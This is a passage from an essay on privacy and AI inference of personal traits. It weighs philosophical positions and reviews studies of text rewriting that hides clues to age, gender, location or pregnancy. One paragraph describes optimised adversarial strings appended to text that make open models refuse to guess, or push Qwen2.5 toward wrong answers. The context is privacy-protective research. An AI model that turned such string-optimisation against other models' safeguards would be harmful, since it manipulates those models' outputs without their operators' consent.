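People who believe in a privacy right against inference could be more lenient than this. Rumbold and Wilson excuse inferences that someone can't help making, and a model may be unable to process a message about nausea and soft cheese without inferring that the writer may be pregnant. On Munch's account, answering a question about ibuprofen isn't obviously an inquiry into whether the woman is pregnant, unless the developer built the model to detect pregnancy.

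All four positions allow the chatbot to warn everyone about ibuprofen or to ask the woman whether she might be pregnant. Supporters of any of them can also oppose giving the guess to her employer, but a defender of the Inference Principle would have to object to how the employer might use it rather than to a loss of privacy.

People who hold any of these positions could probably accept Anthropic's default for memory too. Someone who judges only outcomes might worry that a chatbot that stores less will give worse advice about acne drugs, but users who share that worry can turn storage on. They would still disagree about a guess that the company keeps but never uses.

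### Rewriting text to remove the clues

A user who doesn't trust a company to follow these rules can try to remove the clues before anyone sees them. Shen and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to identify the writer's message, list the clues to each trait, and remove or blur those that aren't essential to the message.

This reduced the share of traits that a model inferred correctly from 60.7% to 41.0% on synthetic comments, and from 65.0% to 35.3% on a second set of texts. An older method, which rewrites the text using feedback from a model that tries to guess the traits, reduced the share further on the synthetic comments, to 33.4%. But it scored 0.721 for preserving the text, compared with 0.923 for the newer tool. Two thirds of that score depends on how much of the original wording remains, so the methods differ less in how well they preserve meaning than the scores suggest.

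Some traits were much harder to hide than others. In the synthetic comments, accuracy on occupation fell from 70.7% to 33.8%, but accuracy on age fell only from 38.7% to 33.3%. In the second set, the tool didn't hide income at all.

Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own rewriting tool, which reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on synthetic comments from 71.2% to 28.4%. When they tested each trait on a smaller model, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 6.9% for location. For gender, it fell from 79.3% to 52.8%, which is close to chance.

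They also tried adding a string of characters to the otherwise unchanged text to make a model refuse to guess. Their program changes parts of the string at random and keeps the version that makes a refusal most likely. This reduced accuracy to below 7% on four open models, but a human reader can still see the clues. The method also needs the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, so they couldn't optimise strings for closed models such as GPT-4o.

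The open model Qwen2.5 tended to guess even after starting to refuse, so the researchers used a string that pushes it towards a wrong answer rather than a refusal. Its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 10.3%. On Hernández's definition of privacy, a wrong answer protects the writer because nobody comes to believe anything true about her, but a writer who objects to being misjudged would be worse off.

Rewriting suits the woman if she is posting on a public forum. It could be dangerous when she asks a chatbot about medicines, because a tool that removed her mentions of nausea and soft cheese would also remove the chatbot's reason to warn her about ibuprofen. Both rewriting tools rely on large language models to find the clues, so unless she can run a good enough model on her own computer, she has to send her original text to another company to have the clues removed.
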